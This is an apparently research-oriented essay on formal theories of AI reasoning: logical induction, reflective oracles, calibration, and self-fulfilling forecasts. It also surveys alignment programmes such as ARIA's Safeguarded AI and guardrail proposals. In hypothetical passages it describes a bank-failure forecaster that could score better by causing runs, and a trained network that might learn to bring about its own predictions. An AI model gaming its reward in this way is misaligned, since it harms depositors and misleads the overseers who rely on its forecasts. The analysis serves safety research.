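Trust in one's future beliefs also needs a blurred threshold. It seems reasonable for an agent to give A at least 80% today if it learns that its price for A tomorrow will be above 80 cents, but this fails when A is "my price for this sentence tomorrow will be below 80 cents", because the agent then knows that A is false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the condition "above 80 cents" with a quantity that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the price moves past 80 cents. The inductor trusts its later prices in this weaker sense. The paradoxical A is no longer a counterexample, because its price will be so close to 80 cents that the quantity is almost zero.

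### Which remedies a Bayesian can use

| Proposal | What it gives up | Attitude to S |
|---|---|---|
| Caie | Coherence | Credences in S and "not S" that don't add up to 1 |
| Campbell-Moore | A single number | A range from 0 to 1 |
| Bowen | A single number | Suspended judgment |
| Christiano and colleagues | Exact self-knowledge | A credence of exactly 1/2 |
| Logical induction | Exact self-knowledge, and exact coherence on any given day | Prices that approach 1/2 |

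Caie and Bowen propose rules for what a rational agent should believe, but neither provides a way to compute the agent's other credences. Campbell-Moore's semantics determines which sentences are true and what probabilities they have, and Christiano and colleagues show that suitable credences exist. Only logical induction is an algorithm, and its response to S results from the traders' attempts to make money, without special programming. But the theorem doesn't give a date by which the price of S must be near 1/2.

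A range of credences protects an agent from bets better than a single price does. An agent whose credences in S run from 0 to 1 will pay nothing for a ticket worth a dollar if S is true, and won't sell one for less than a dollar, so the bookmaker who knows its attitude can't take 50 cents from it. A logical inductor has to trade at its price and is safe only from the traders its criterion covers. But the first agent's range will never narrow, however long it thinks about S.

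An ordinary Bayesian can't accept Caie's proposal, since coherence is part of the Bayesian model. A Bayesian can use ranges or suspend judgment only by keeping a set of priors instead of a single one. Christiano and colleagues show that approximate self-knowledge is compatible with a single coherent distribution, though a Bayesian who relies on their result must accept its odd treatment of "for some number" claims. A Bayesian can also turn the apparent coin toss into a real one by consulting a reflective oracle, which may answer at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold.

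## A Bayesian reply: universal prediction with reflective oracles

Much of the case against a single Bayesian prior is that an agent's hypotheses are usually too simple to describe worlds that contain other reasoners. Since 2015, several researchers have answered this objection while keeping the prior. They give every program, including the agent's hypotheses, access to a reflective oracle, which answers queries about programs that may also query it. The resulting predictor is still one probability distribution that updates by conditioning, but it learns rules that describe only part of the world and is calibrated on every sequence.

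### The grain of truth problem

Suppose two players repeat a game forever, and each has a prior over the other's possible strategies. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if each player maximizes expected payoff and gives positive weight to the other's actual strategy, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The condition on the priors, called a grain of truth, is a form of realizability for worlds that contain other learners. It is hard to meet because each player's strategy is a best response to that player's own prior, so the priors must contain strategies computed from priors like themselves.

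*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player scores more by defecting than by cooperating, but both players score more if both cooperate than if both defect. The paper considers a list of strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", one for each t, plus a version that defects only after the other player has. Whatever prior a player has over this list, a best response is also on the list. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the list may no longer contain a best response.

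Solomonoff's class has the same gap, since it doesn't include an agent that acts on the mixture's uncomputable forecasts. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why a more powerful computer doesn't help. If we gave every program an ordinary oracle, such as one that reveals which programs halt, the old forecasts would become computable, but the best predictor for the enlarged class would be uncomputable even with that oracle.

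### An oracle that may toss a coin

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced an oracle that can answer at random in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A query to the oracle is a question about whether a program T outputs 1 with probability greater than a fraction p. T may toss coins and may itself query the oracle. Later versions also give T the data so far. If T always halts with output 0 or 1, a reflective oracle must answer yes when the probability is greater than p and no when it is less. When the probability equals p, the oracle may choose between yes and no at random, with any probabilities.

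A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

- If r is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, so r would be 1.
- If r is above 1/2, the program outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, so r would be 0.

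Both cases lead to a contradiction, so r = 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle may randomize. If the threshold is 0.8 instead, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.2, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.8. A logical inductor's price for the corresponding sentence also approaches 0.8.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle exists, but their proof doesn't show how to find one. Leike and colleagues gave a procedure that approximates one in stages. At stage k, it assigns answer probabilities to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k). It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks that their outputs so far don't contradict the answers. The next stage refines the answers, and the procedure backtracks if no refinement passes the check. Every answer eventually settles, but nobody can tell when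 it has. A function that a program can approximate in this way is called limit computable, and Solomonoff's forecasts are also limit computable.

The oracle also handles programs whose output probabilities sum to less than 1, such as one that outputs 0 or 1 with probability 0.4 each and otherwise hangs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines the oracle so that it must treat this program as if it output 1 with some fixed probability q between 0.4 and 0.6. The oracle answers yes for thresholds below q and no for thresholds above it, so any program can find q to any accuracy by binary search. The oracle thus completes every such semimeasure into a probability distribution, and all programs that query it find the same one.

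### A class that contains its own best predictor

Each reflective oracle defines a class of all the distributions that programs with access to it produce, after completion. Leike and colleagues argued in a 2016 paper that this class contains a predictor that dominates every member, as well as the best strategies of agents who use such a predictor. Wyeth and colleagues found that the paper had not fully proved its solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and supplied the missing construction.

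The obstacle is that each forecast requires dividing by the mixture's probability for the data so far, which a program can only approximate from below. Wyeth and colleagues' program contains a description of itself. It uses the oracle to look up its own completed forecasts for the earlier bits, and divides by their product instead. The completed program is a probability distribution ξ that belongs to the class and satisfies

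ξ(x) ≥ Σ wᵥ v(x), for every string x,

where the sum covers the whole class. With the oracle, a program can compute each of ξ's forecasts to any accuracy.

Putnam's argument seems to forbid this, because a program can query the oracle on whether ξ gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, then output the less likely bit. But this program belongs to the class, so ξ dominates it and must learn to predict it. Whenever ξ's forecast differs from 1/2, the program's next bit is certain and the forecast misses by more than 1/2, which adds more than 1/4 to the total squared error. Solomonoff's bound limits the expected total to about 35 for a 100-bit program, so the forecast differs from 1/2 fewer than about 140 times on average. At all other steps the forecast is exactly 1/2, and the oracle picks the bit at random.

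Agents can also use the oracle to choose actions. Suppose two actions have expected utilities u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. Fallenstein and colleagues apply this method to matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Two ordinary programs with access to each other's code can't both predict correctly, and they loop forever if each simulates the other. With the oracle, both players play heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues study players who have to learn each other's strategies. If these players know the payoffs of a repeated game and use a dominant prior over the strategies in the class, their play comes close to a Nash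 equilibrium.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an agent whose hypotheses include the agent itself. Each hypothesis is a program for a whole universe, so the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can therefore treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice and cooperate, even though defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory.

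The same work criticizes reflective oracles for arbitrarily assigning the probability of programs that never halt, so that hypotheses which predict nothing still influence the forecast. It proposes a different oracle that answers questions only about the universal mixture and leaves this probability out. But with this oracle, all agents must share one prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action, which limits how far ahead it can plan.

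### When every even bit repeats the one before

Kusum asks what the reflective predictor ξ learns when no hypothesis in the class describes all the data. Take a sequence such as

00 11 11 00 11 …

in which every even bit repeats the previous bit, while the odd bits are arbitrary. An opponent might choose them by a method that no program can follow. Solomonoff's convergence theorem then doesn't apply, because the data don't come from a computable distribution.

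Kusum compares ξ with a hypothesis ν built from ξ's own forecasts. ν makes the same forecast as ξ for each odd-numbered bit, and assigns probability 1 to each even-numbered bit repeating the one before it. A program with the oracle can compute ξ's forecasts and therefore ν's, so ν belongs to the class. If it takes 100 bits to describe ν, including a constant that depends on the coding, then by dominance ν(x)/ξ(x) is never more than 2^100.

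Both probabilities are products of forecasts, and the factors for the odd bits are the same in ν and ξ, so they cancel. If the sequence follows the rule, what remains is one factor of 1/ξ(repeat) for each even bit. Taking logarithms, we get

Σ −ln ξ(repeat) ≤ 100 × ln 2, or about 69,

where the sum runs over all the even bits, however long the sequence. An even bit costs at least ln 2 if ξ gave the repeat a probability of one half or less. This can happen at most 100 times, and the probability of a repeat must converge to 1. The odd bits make no difference because ν and ξ do equally badly on them.

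The argument fails for Solomonoff's original mixture M, since no hypothesis on its list can reproduce its forecasts. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) showed in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that M can fail to learn this rule. They choose a large number n and build a string one bit at a time. Whenever M's probability for one continuation turns out to exceed 2^(−n), they add the other bit. This process must stop, and it ends in a string z whose two continuations each have probability at most 2^(−n). But z has a much larger probability, because a short program containing n can print z and then nothing more. After z, M assigns a probability close to 1 to there being no further bits. Lattimore and colleagues join many such strings together and write every bit twice. The resulting sequence follows the rule, but M's probability for the repeated bit keeps dropping below a fixed level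 that is less than 1.

M fails here because it assigns some probability to the sequence ending. Lattimore and colleagues proved that a normalized version of M, with its forecasts for 0 and 1 rescaled to add up to 1, eventually predicts every bit that a computable rule determines. A Bayesian therefore doesn't need a reflective oracle to learn partial rules of this kind.

The oracle's advantage is smaller errors. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, measured how fast the normalized version learns. The sum of its squared errors on the predictable bits is finite, but the proven bound grows exponentially with the length of the rule, and it is unknown whether a much smaller bound holds. The sum of the unsquared errors has no bound, and it can grow almost as fast as the logarithm of the number of bits even if the rule is just that every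 even bit is 0. With the reflective predictor, the sum of the unsquared errors for a 100-bit description is at most 69, because an error of 1 − p is never larger than −ln p.

### Rules that give only a range

Kusum's main theorem covers rules that put computable lower and upper limits on the probability of the next bit. For example, a rule might put the chance of rain after a wet day between 60% and 80%, and set no limits after a dry day. Such a rule is a partial hypothesis of the kind infra-Bayesians use.

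Here the comparison hypothesis moves any of ξ's forecasts that fall outside the permitted range to its nearest edge. Suppose ξ forecasts 0.5, the nearest edge is 0.6, and the true chance is also 0.6. Moving the forecast to 0.6 lowers the expected logarithmic loss from 0.693 to 0.673. If a forecast lies a distance d outside a range that contains the true probability, moving it to the edge lowers the expected loss by at least 2d². Dominance limits the total expected reduction to about 69 for a 100-bit description, so the expected sum of the squared distances is at most about 35. On average, at most about 3,500 forecasts in an infinite sequence are more than 10 percentage points outside the range. This bound holds however the true probabilities vary within the range, even if they are not computable.

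A rule can also give exact probabilities for some bits and leave the rest unspecified. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether normalized Solomonoff induction learns such rules. Kusum's theorem shows that the reflective predictor does, but leaves their question open. Kosoy's earlier forecasting theorem covers more general constraints, but Kusum's applies to a Solomonoff-style predictor and limits the total error.

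The theorem doesn't determine where in the range a forecast will fall. If nothing else in the data is predictable, that depends on the prior.

### Calibration on every sequence

Unlike Dawid's Bayesian, the reflective predictor is calibrated whatever the data turn out to be.

To check the forecasts near 0.7, choose a weight w(p) that is 1 for forecasts p close to 0.7 and fades to zero on both sides. Then let a comparison hypothesis multiply ξ's probability for each outcome y by

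1 + ε × w(p) × (y − p),

with a small ε such as 0.05. This hypothesis is a Skeptic who buys ε × w(p) tickets for every dollar of capital, and its probability for the data divided by ξ's is Skeptic's capital. Because the hypothesis belongs to the class, dominance puts a ceiling on the capital. But by the argument that proved the law of large numbers, the capital would grow without limit if forecasts near 0.7 stayed too low on average. A negative ε covers forecasts that are too high. If the hypothesis has a 100-bit description, the forecasts in the band can't still be 10 percentage points too low on average after 28,000 of them at full weight.

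The reflective predictor doesn't need the recalibration that Dawid found incoherent, because corrected versions of its own forecasts are already among its hypotheses.

This is consistent with Oakes's theorem that no prior can be calibrated on every sequence. Kusum requires the weight to be computable from approximations to the forecast, so the weight can't jump. Against Dawid's adversary, ξ still loses at least ln 2 on every bit, but its forecasts cluster around 0.5 and look calibrated when grouped into blurred bands, as defensive forecasts do.

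These arguments all use hypotheses that a program can compute from ξ's forecasts. Kusum also shows that programs can compute every hypothesis in the class from the forecasts of some dominant predictor. This predictor stores the hypotheses' probabilities in its forecasts after the strings 0, 10, 110 and so on. No sequence begins with more than one of these strings, so storing the probabilities this way adds at most ln 3, or about 1.1, to the total loss. Such a predictor determines its whole hypothesis class, but it is unknown whether ξ does.

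### Choosing the weights and the oracle

The reflective predictor still has a universal prior, so the choice of universal machine affects early forecasts as much as it did for Solomonoff.

This approach also requires choosing an oracle, because many different oracles are reflective. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver wants to swerve to the same side as the other. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to choose left, for both to choose right, or for each to toss a coin, in which case they collide half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. The choice of oracle therefore determines what happens when the drivers first meet. The results about players who learn each other's strategies also assume that the players all share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the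 convergence they prove is only as natural as this assumption.

### Unproved mathematics

Reflective oracles help with self-reference, but these results don't provide a theory of logical uncertainty. For example, a program that computes the 10^100th decimal digit of π and outputs 1 if it is a 7 always halts, so a single query with a threshold of 1/2 reveals the answer. An agent with the oracle is never uncertain about the result of a computation that halts, so it wouldn't assign a credence of 10% to the digit being a 7.

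For a program that may never finish, the answer can be meaningless. Let a program search for a counterexample to a conjecture and output 1 if it finds one. If there is no counterexample, the program runs forever, and the oracle may assign it any probability. A value of 0.3 would not mean that a counterexample is 30% likely. (It would show that there is none, since a program that finds one outputs 1 for certain.)

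Approximating the oracle doesn't produce sensible estimates along the way either. Leike and colleagues' procedure checks only that the answers are consistent with the computations so far. Until the program for the digit of π has finished, the procedure may assign 90% probability to the digit being a 7, and nothing in it moves that probability toward the 10% a logical inductor would assign.

### Acting on the forecasts

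Kusum's theorems are about forecasts. An agent that acts on these forecasts maximizes expected value under ξ and pays no special attention to the worst case, but in some situations calibration makes that attention unnecessary. Suppose a partial hypothesis allows any chance of rain between 30% and 70%, and every day the agent can pay 50 cents for a ticket worth 1 dollar if it rains. An infra-Bayesian agent with only this hypothesis refuses, because in the worst case it loses 20 cents on average. An agent with the reflective predictor can buy a fraction of a ticket, increasing the fraction gradually from zero as its forecast rises above 50%. Calibration guarantees that in the long run its average loss per ticket is not above zero. This works because the agent sees the weather whether or not it buys, and buying doesn't affect the weather.

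An agent that sees only the results of its own actions has no such protection, even if its prior contains the truth. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, for players who don't know what game they are playing. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds, and either player could do better by changing strategy. But each player's prior gives a high probability to earning nothing ever again if it departs from its routine. Since both routines earn something, neither player tries anything else, so neither learns that this belief is false. Their play therefore never approaches an equilibrium, even though both are Bayesians with a grain of truth.

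To remedy this, Leike and colleagues have players explore by Thompson sampling. The probability that these players play nearly best responses approaches 1, even in games they have to learn. However, the standard behind this result compares an agent only with the best it could still do from its present situation, so an agent that explores its way into a trap where every action earns nothing meets the standard.

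## What each framework asks the designer of an AI to specify

The choice of a reflective oracle can determine which equilibrium a group of agents reaches, and a designer faces a similar choice whenever an AI's forecasts affect the events they predict. For example, if depositors read an AI's forecasts of bank failures, a forecast that a sound bank will fail can start a run on it.

### Two forecasts that both come true

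Suppose each bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. The AI publishes a probability p of failure. Depositors ignore forecasts of up to 30%. Above 70%, they all rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails 90% of the time. Between 30% and 70%, the chance of failure is 2p − 0.5.

If the AI publishes 10% for each of 1,000 such banks, about 100 of them fail. If it publishes 90% for each, about 900 fail. The AI is perfectly calibrated in both cases. (A forecast of 50% also comes true, since 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.)

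The quadratic score can't decide between forecasts of 10% and 90% if each would match the true chance. The expected penalty for such a forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 in both cases. If a run brought banks down 98% of the time, a forecast of 98% would have an expected penalty of about 0.02, so an AI rewarded only for accuracy would score better by starting runs.

Several methods in this report would pick a forecast here for reasons unrelated to banks. Defensive forecasting, given a single expert who knows how depositors respond, starts its search at 50% and stops there because that forecast agrees with the expert. Half the banks then fail. A reflective oracle can produce any of the three forecasts, depending on which oracle is used. In a logical inductor's market, traders who can't tell the banks apart have nothing to gain at any of the three prices.

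One remedy is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Here the answer is 10%, which stays correct after publication. But a weaker bank might have a 40% chance of failing if nobody read the forecast, and publishing that number might lead readers to withdraw enough money to raise the chance to 60%. The published 40% would then be wrong.

The table lists what a designer would have to write down for the bank forecaster under each framework.

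| Framework | What the designer writes down | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian prior | Complete theories of banks and depositors, with weights | Total loss close to that of the best theory on the list | Good forecasts if every theory is wrong |
| Prior with a reflective oracle | A universal machine and an oracle | Total loss close to that of the best hypothesis in its class, which can include worlds that contain the forecaster | A harmless choice among self-fulfilling forecasts |
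| Conformal prediction | A score for surprising outcomes and an error rate | The error rate, if old and new banks are exchangeable | Coverage once publication changes behavior |
| Betting game | Skeptic's strategies and the money behind each | Correct probabilities rarely make Skeptic rich | Detection of faults that no strategy exploits |
| Defensive forecasting | Tests, and how much each counts | Small average errors on every test in the long run | Insight beyond the tests |
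| Credal set | A set of theories and a rule for choosing | No certain loss from bets at its prices | Learning, if the set is too wide |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Partial theories, weights and payoffs | For learnable classes, the worst-case value under a true partial theory | Gains above that value |
| Logical induction | Axioms and an ordered list of traders | No fast trader with limited losses makes unlimited profit | A good price by any given date |

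Most of these guarantees concern prediction. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, adamShimi (2021) points out that an agent that acts needs guarantees about the value of what it obtains. Infra-Bayesianism provides some, so its designer has to specify payoffs as well.

### From forecasts to choices

Publishing a forecast is an action. If each bank failure costs 100 million dollars, the expected cost per bank is 10 million dollars after publishing 10% and 90 million after publishing 90%, so an agent that minimizes expected cost publishes 10%.

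This calculation requires the chance of failure after each possible announcement, including announcements the AI never makes. Suppose a logical inductor sets the AI's credences, and the AI has been publishing 50%. The inductor gives "the AI publishes 10%" a price of 0.0001 and "the AI publishes 10% and the bank fails" a price of 0.00008. Dividing the second price by the first gives an 80% chance of failure after a forecast of 10%, although the true chance is 10%. The AI therefore keeps publishing 50%. Since it never publishes 10%, shares in both statements end up worthless, and no trader can make steady money by correcting the ratio.

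The AI could occasionally publish a random forecast, which would expose the mistake. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, accept that this works but don't want a theory of rationality to require randomness. They also give an example in which the values of untaken options lead to contradiction. An agent chooses between half a dollar and an option that pays 1 dollar if the agent's own program takes the half dollar on this problem, and nothing otherwise. The second option is therefore worth 1 dollar if the agent takes the half dollar, but nothing if the agent takes the second option. So no deterministic agent can know the value of both options and choose the better one.

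### Hypotheses that bid for control

Oesterheld and colleagues' agents never estimate what an untaken option would have paid. In each round, the agent picks an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and names a reward, called its promise. It doesn't have to describe the world at all. The agent chooses by holding an auction:

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or all its money if it has less than that.
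2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance, so that even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again.

Suppose the bank forecaster's reward is 1 if the bank survives and 0 otherwise. Hypothesis A recommends publishing 10% and promises 0.85. It earns 0.9 on average, so it gains an average of 0.05 each time it wins. Hypothesis B recommends publishing 90% and promises 0.95. It has to bid more than 0.85 to beat A but earns only 0.1 on average, so it loses an average of at least 0.75 each time it wins. If the ith hypothesis on the list gets an allowance of 1/(t × i²) in round t, and B is third, B receives about 1.6 over a million rounds, which is enough to test it about twice.

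Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion of rationality has two parts. First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must have tested it often enough to justify ignoring it. In those tests, the total predicted reward must exceed the total actual reward by an amount that grows without limit.

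The auction meets the first requirement because no hypothesis that has won an auction can go into debt, so the agent's total overestimate is at most the total allowance, about 24 over a million rounds. The auction meets the second because a hypothesis that is still too poor to win must have lost its whole allowance, and each hypothesis's allowance grows without limit.

The designer has to choose the list of hypotheses, its order and the allowance. Order matters, as it does for the traders in a logical inductor. With the allowance above, the hundredth hypothesis would need more than 10^2,000 rounds to accumulate enough to outbid a rival that bids 0.5. With an allowance of 1/(√t × i²), the same hypothesis would need about 6 million rounds, but the bound on overestimation in the first million rounds would rise from 24 to about 3,300.

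If the agent can quickly identify an option that pays at least L, it earns at least L per round on average in the long run. In the half-dollar example, a hypothesis that recommends taking the half dollar and predicts a payoff of 0.5 is always right. The agent can't ignore that hypothesis indefinitely, so it ends up taking the half dollar nearly every time. Likewise, if no fast program can predict distant binary digits of π, the agent learns to prefer a sure 0.6 to a bet that pays the value of the digit.

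The criterion sometimes conflicts with low regret. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1 is then worth 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 is worth p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but earns only 0.25, the least possible in this problem.

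The theory covers only the long run and counts only the reward in the current round, and these limits matter for the bank forecaster. An agent that published 10% for every bank, including doomed ones, would eventually lose its readers' trust, but the criterion doesn't count that loss. The agent must also be slightly slower than the hypotheses it evaluates. Otherwise a hypothesis could simulate the agent, predict a reward of 1 for an option the agent won't take, and never be tested.

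The criterion also doesn't determine where several such agents will end up. Two of them playing the same game repeatedly can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, these patterns include mutual cooperation and many mixtures that are worse than it for both agents.

### Three research programmes

*Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding application by Kosoy, describes a learning-theoretic agenda that includes infra-Bayesianism. The aim is to prove, under stated assumptions, that a method for aligning an AI works. One strand concerns learning faster by exploiting the way regularities in the world combine. The second concerns agents that reason about their own reasoning. Kosoy expects this strand to cover logical uncertainty and irreversible mistakes, both weak points of the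 existing theory. The third uses partial hypotheses to study several agents learning about each other.

So far the programme has produced definitions, regret bounds and, in Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 work, an efficient learner for one special class of robust bandits. They call this result a small step toward alignment. Kosoy names a candidate alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation, but proving that it works is still a goal. In the bank forecaster example, a designer can already use the theory to specify that depositors may respond in any way within certain limits, but there is not yet a method for building a forecaster that learns those limits efficiently in a realistic setting.

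*Safeguarded AI* (2024) sets out the original plan for a programme that David Dalrymple designed for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. People and AI systems would together write a formal model of whatever part of the world a task involves. Because a single probability distribution would imply too much knowledge, they would specify a class of models. The plan presents credal sets as the simplest way to combine probabilities with Knightian uncertainty. An AI system would count as safe only if the probability of harm stayed below an agreed limit under every model in the class.

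The plan has since changed. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier AI advanced so quickly that training specialized systems to use the programme's tools no longer seemed the best investment. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools for modeling and verification, but keeps the goal of a language that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.

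That language had not yet been delivered in May 2026, and the programme ends in late 2027. Work on particular applications is more concrete. According to the programme's current page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one team has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, and eight new projects with £22 million will test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. ARIA also funded Kosoy's research as one of the programme's theory projects.

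In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a Bayesian alternative called Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own and would generate theories that explain the data, weight them by their posterior probabilities, and answer questions by averaging over them. It could serve as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the chance is too high. The proposal is a plan for the full system, though researchers have trained neural networks to sample explanations in proportion to their probability on much smaller problems.

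Averaging over theories and checking every model can give different verdicts. Suppose an AI proposes to publish a warning about a bank, and the rules allow it to raise the chance of failure by at most 10 percentage points. Under one theory, depositors stay calm and the warning adds 1 point. Under another they panic, and it adds 80. A guardrail that gives the panic a credence of 10% calculates an average of

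0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 80 = 8.9 points,

and allows the warning. A check of every model in a class that includes the panic blocks it. The stricter check needs no weights, but somebody has to decide which theories belong in the class. If it includes every conceivable panic, the AI can never warn anyone.

### Should an ideal of reasoning guide design?

All three programmes assume that a mathematical account of good reasoning can help people build safe AI. adamShimi notes that many alignment researchers agree that experiments alone can't show an AI is safe, but disagree about whether mathematics can supply the missing guarantee.

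The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticized one version of this assumption in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). Strong Bayesianism holds that Bayesian reasoning is the ideal that lesser reasoners approximate. Ngo compares this ideal to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every response in a table. If the table held the best response to every possible input, Blockhead would act like a superintelligent agent for as long as the table lasted, but studying it would reveal nothing about thinking. Similarly, a Solomonoff reasoner simulates every computable universe, which may be a different activity from reasoning.

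Ngo also argues that people can't follow the Bayesian ideal by imitating it. An ideal Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion from its old evidence, and gains nothing by making predictions before the data arrive. A person who stopped rethinking old evidence or making predictions in advance would reason worse. Advocates have to say which habits to copy, and Ngo thinks they choose mostly by their own good sense.

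A reader answered with the Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine of maximum efficiency. Nobody can build one, but engineers learn from it where real engines waste heat. This is a good reply to the claim that an unbuildable ideal must be useless. But Carnot's formula also sets a limit of a kind that the theories of reasoning lack. No engine running between 600 and 300 kelvins can turn more than half its heat into work, so engineers know how much room for improvement remains. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that logical induction sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded computing power can do, and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs.

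Another reader defended Bayesian models as useful fictions. Economists use them to describe bargaining and conflict, and AIs that could state their beliefs as priors and their preferences as utilities might find a fair compromise more easily. Ngo doubted that such models capture much about complicated agents, and compared using them to studying animals by assuming they are all infinitely large.

*Why I'm not a Bayesian* (Ngo 2024) objects to the form of the Bayesian ideal rather than its size. Bayesians assign probabilities to statements that are either true or false, whereas scientists mostly build models that are partly right. "The Earth is a sphere" is wrong in detail but much closer to the truth than "the Earth is flat". Ngo treats Bayesian reasoning as the special case in which we already have all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is true. The hard part for the bank forecaster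 would be thinking of the run on deposits as a possibility.

John Wentworth replied that a Bayesian can handle most of Ngo's examples. The meaning of a statement can depend on a larger probabilistic model, and "roughly a sphere" needs a margin of error in kilometers, not a degree of truth. Wentworth conceded that Bayesian theory says little about how to find good models, but did not think it hinders the search. The reply deals well with vague language but helps less with the problem of missing hypotheses.

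Ngo suspected in 2020 that the same objections applied to logical inductors, but later came to see the inductors as a major step toward a formal theory of science. Like a scientific theory, a trader in a logical inductor can specialize in one subject, and several traders can be right at once. A trader's wealth measures something like how far to trust it. Ngo noted that the account is still incomplete, because traders earn nothing for explaining old evidence and can't pass on their credit to an improved version of themselves. Wealth is also an imperfect measure of truth, because if a theory split its money among ten near copies, each would have a tenth of the wealth but be about as true as the original.

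A reader objected that the published algorithm sets traders' starting budgets by their position on a list rather than by merit, and has to keep running every trader. Oesterheld and colleagues' auction is closer to what Ngo wants in this respect, because a hypothesis loses influence over the agent's actions if its promised rewards repeatedly fail to arrive.

### What a specification leaves unproved

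A specification of ideal reasoning doesn't show that a trained system follows it. Suppose a company trains a neural network on records of past banks and rewards it for accuracy. Nobody published forecasts for those banks, so the forecasts in training had no effect on the outcomes. Training could produce a network that predicts what will happen, or one that outputs whichever forecast would bring about the most predictable outcome. Both would give the same answers on every past bank and get the same score. They would differ only after the company started publishing forecasts, when the second network might forecast a 98% chance of failure and be right because publishing the forecast caused the bank to fail.

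The company can't learn which network it has from a theorem about ideal agents. It would need evidence about the network itself, for example from publishing forecasts in a small trial or from examining how the network computes them. Ammann's programme aims to prove that a system meets its specification by having an AI search for a certificate, which a small, trusted program then checks. But the certificate covers the network only in combination with a formal model of its surroundings. If the model leaves out the depositors' reaction, a network with a valid certificate could still start a run.
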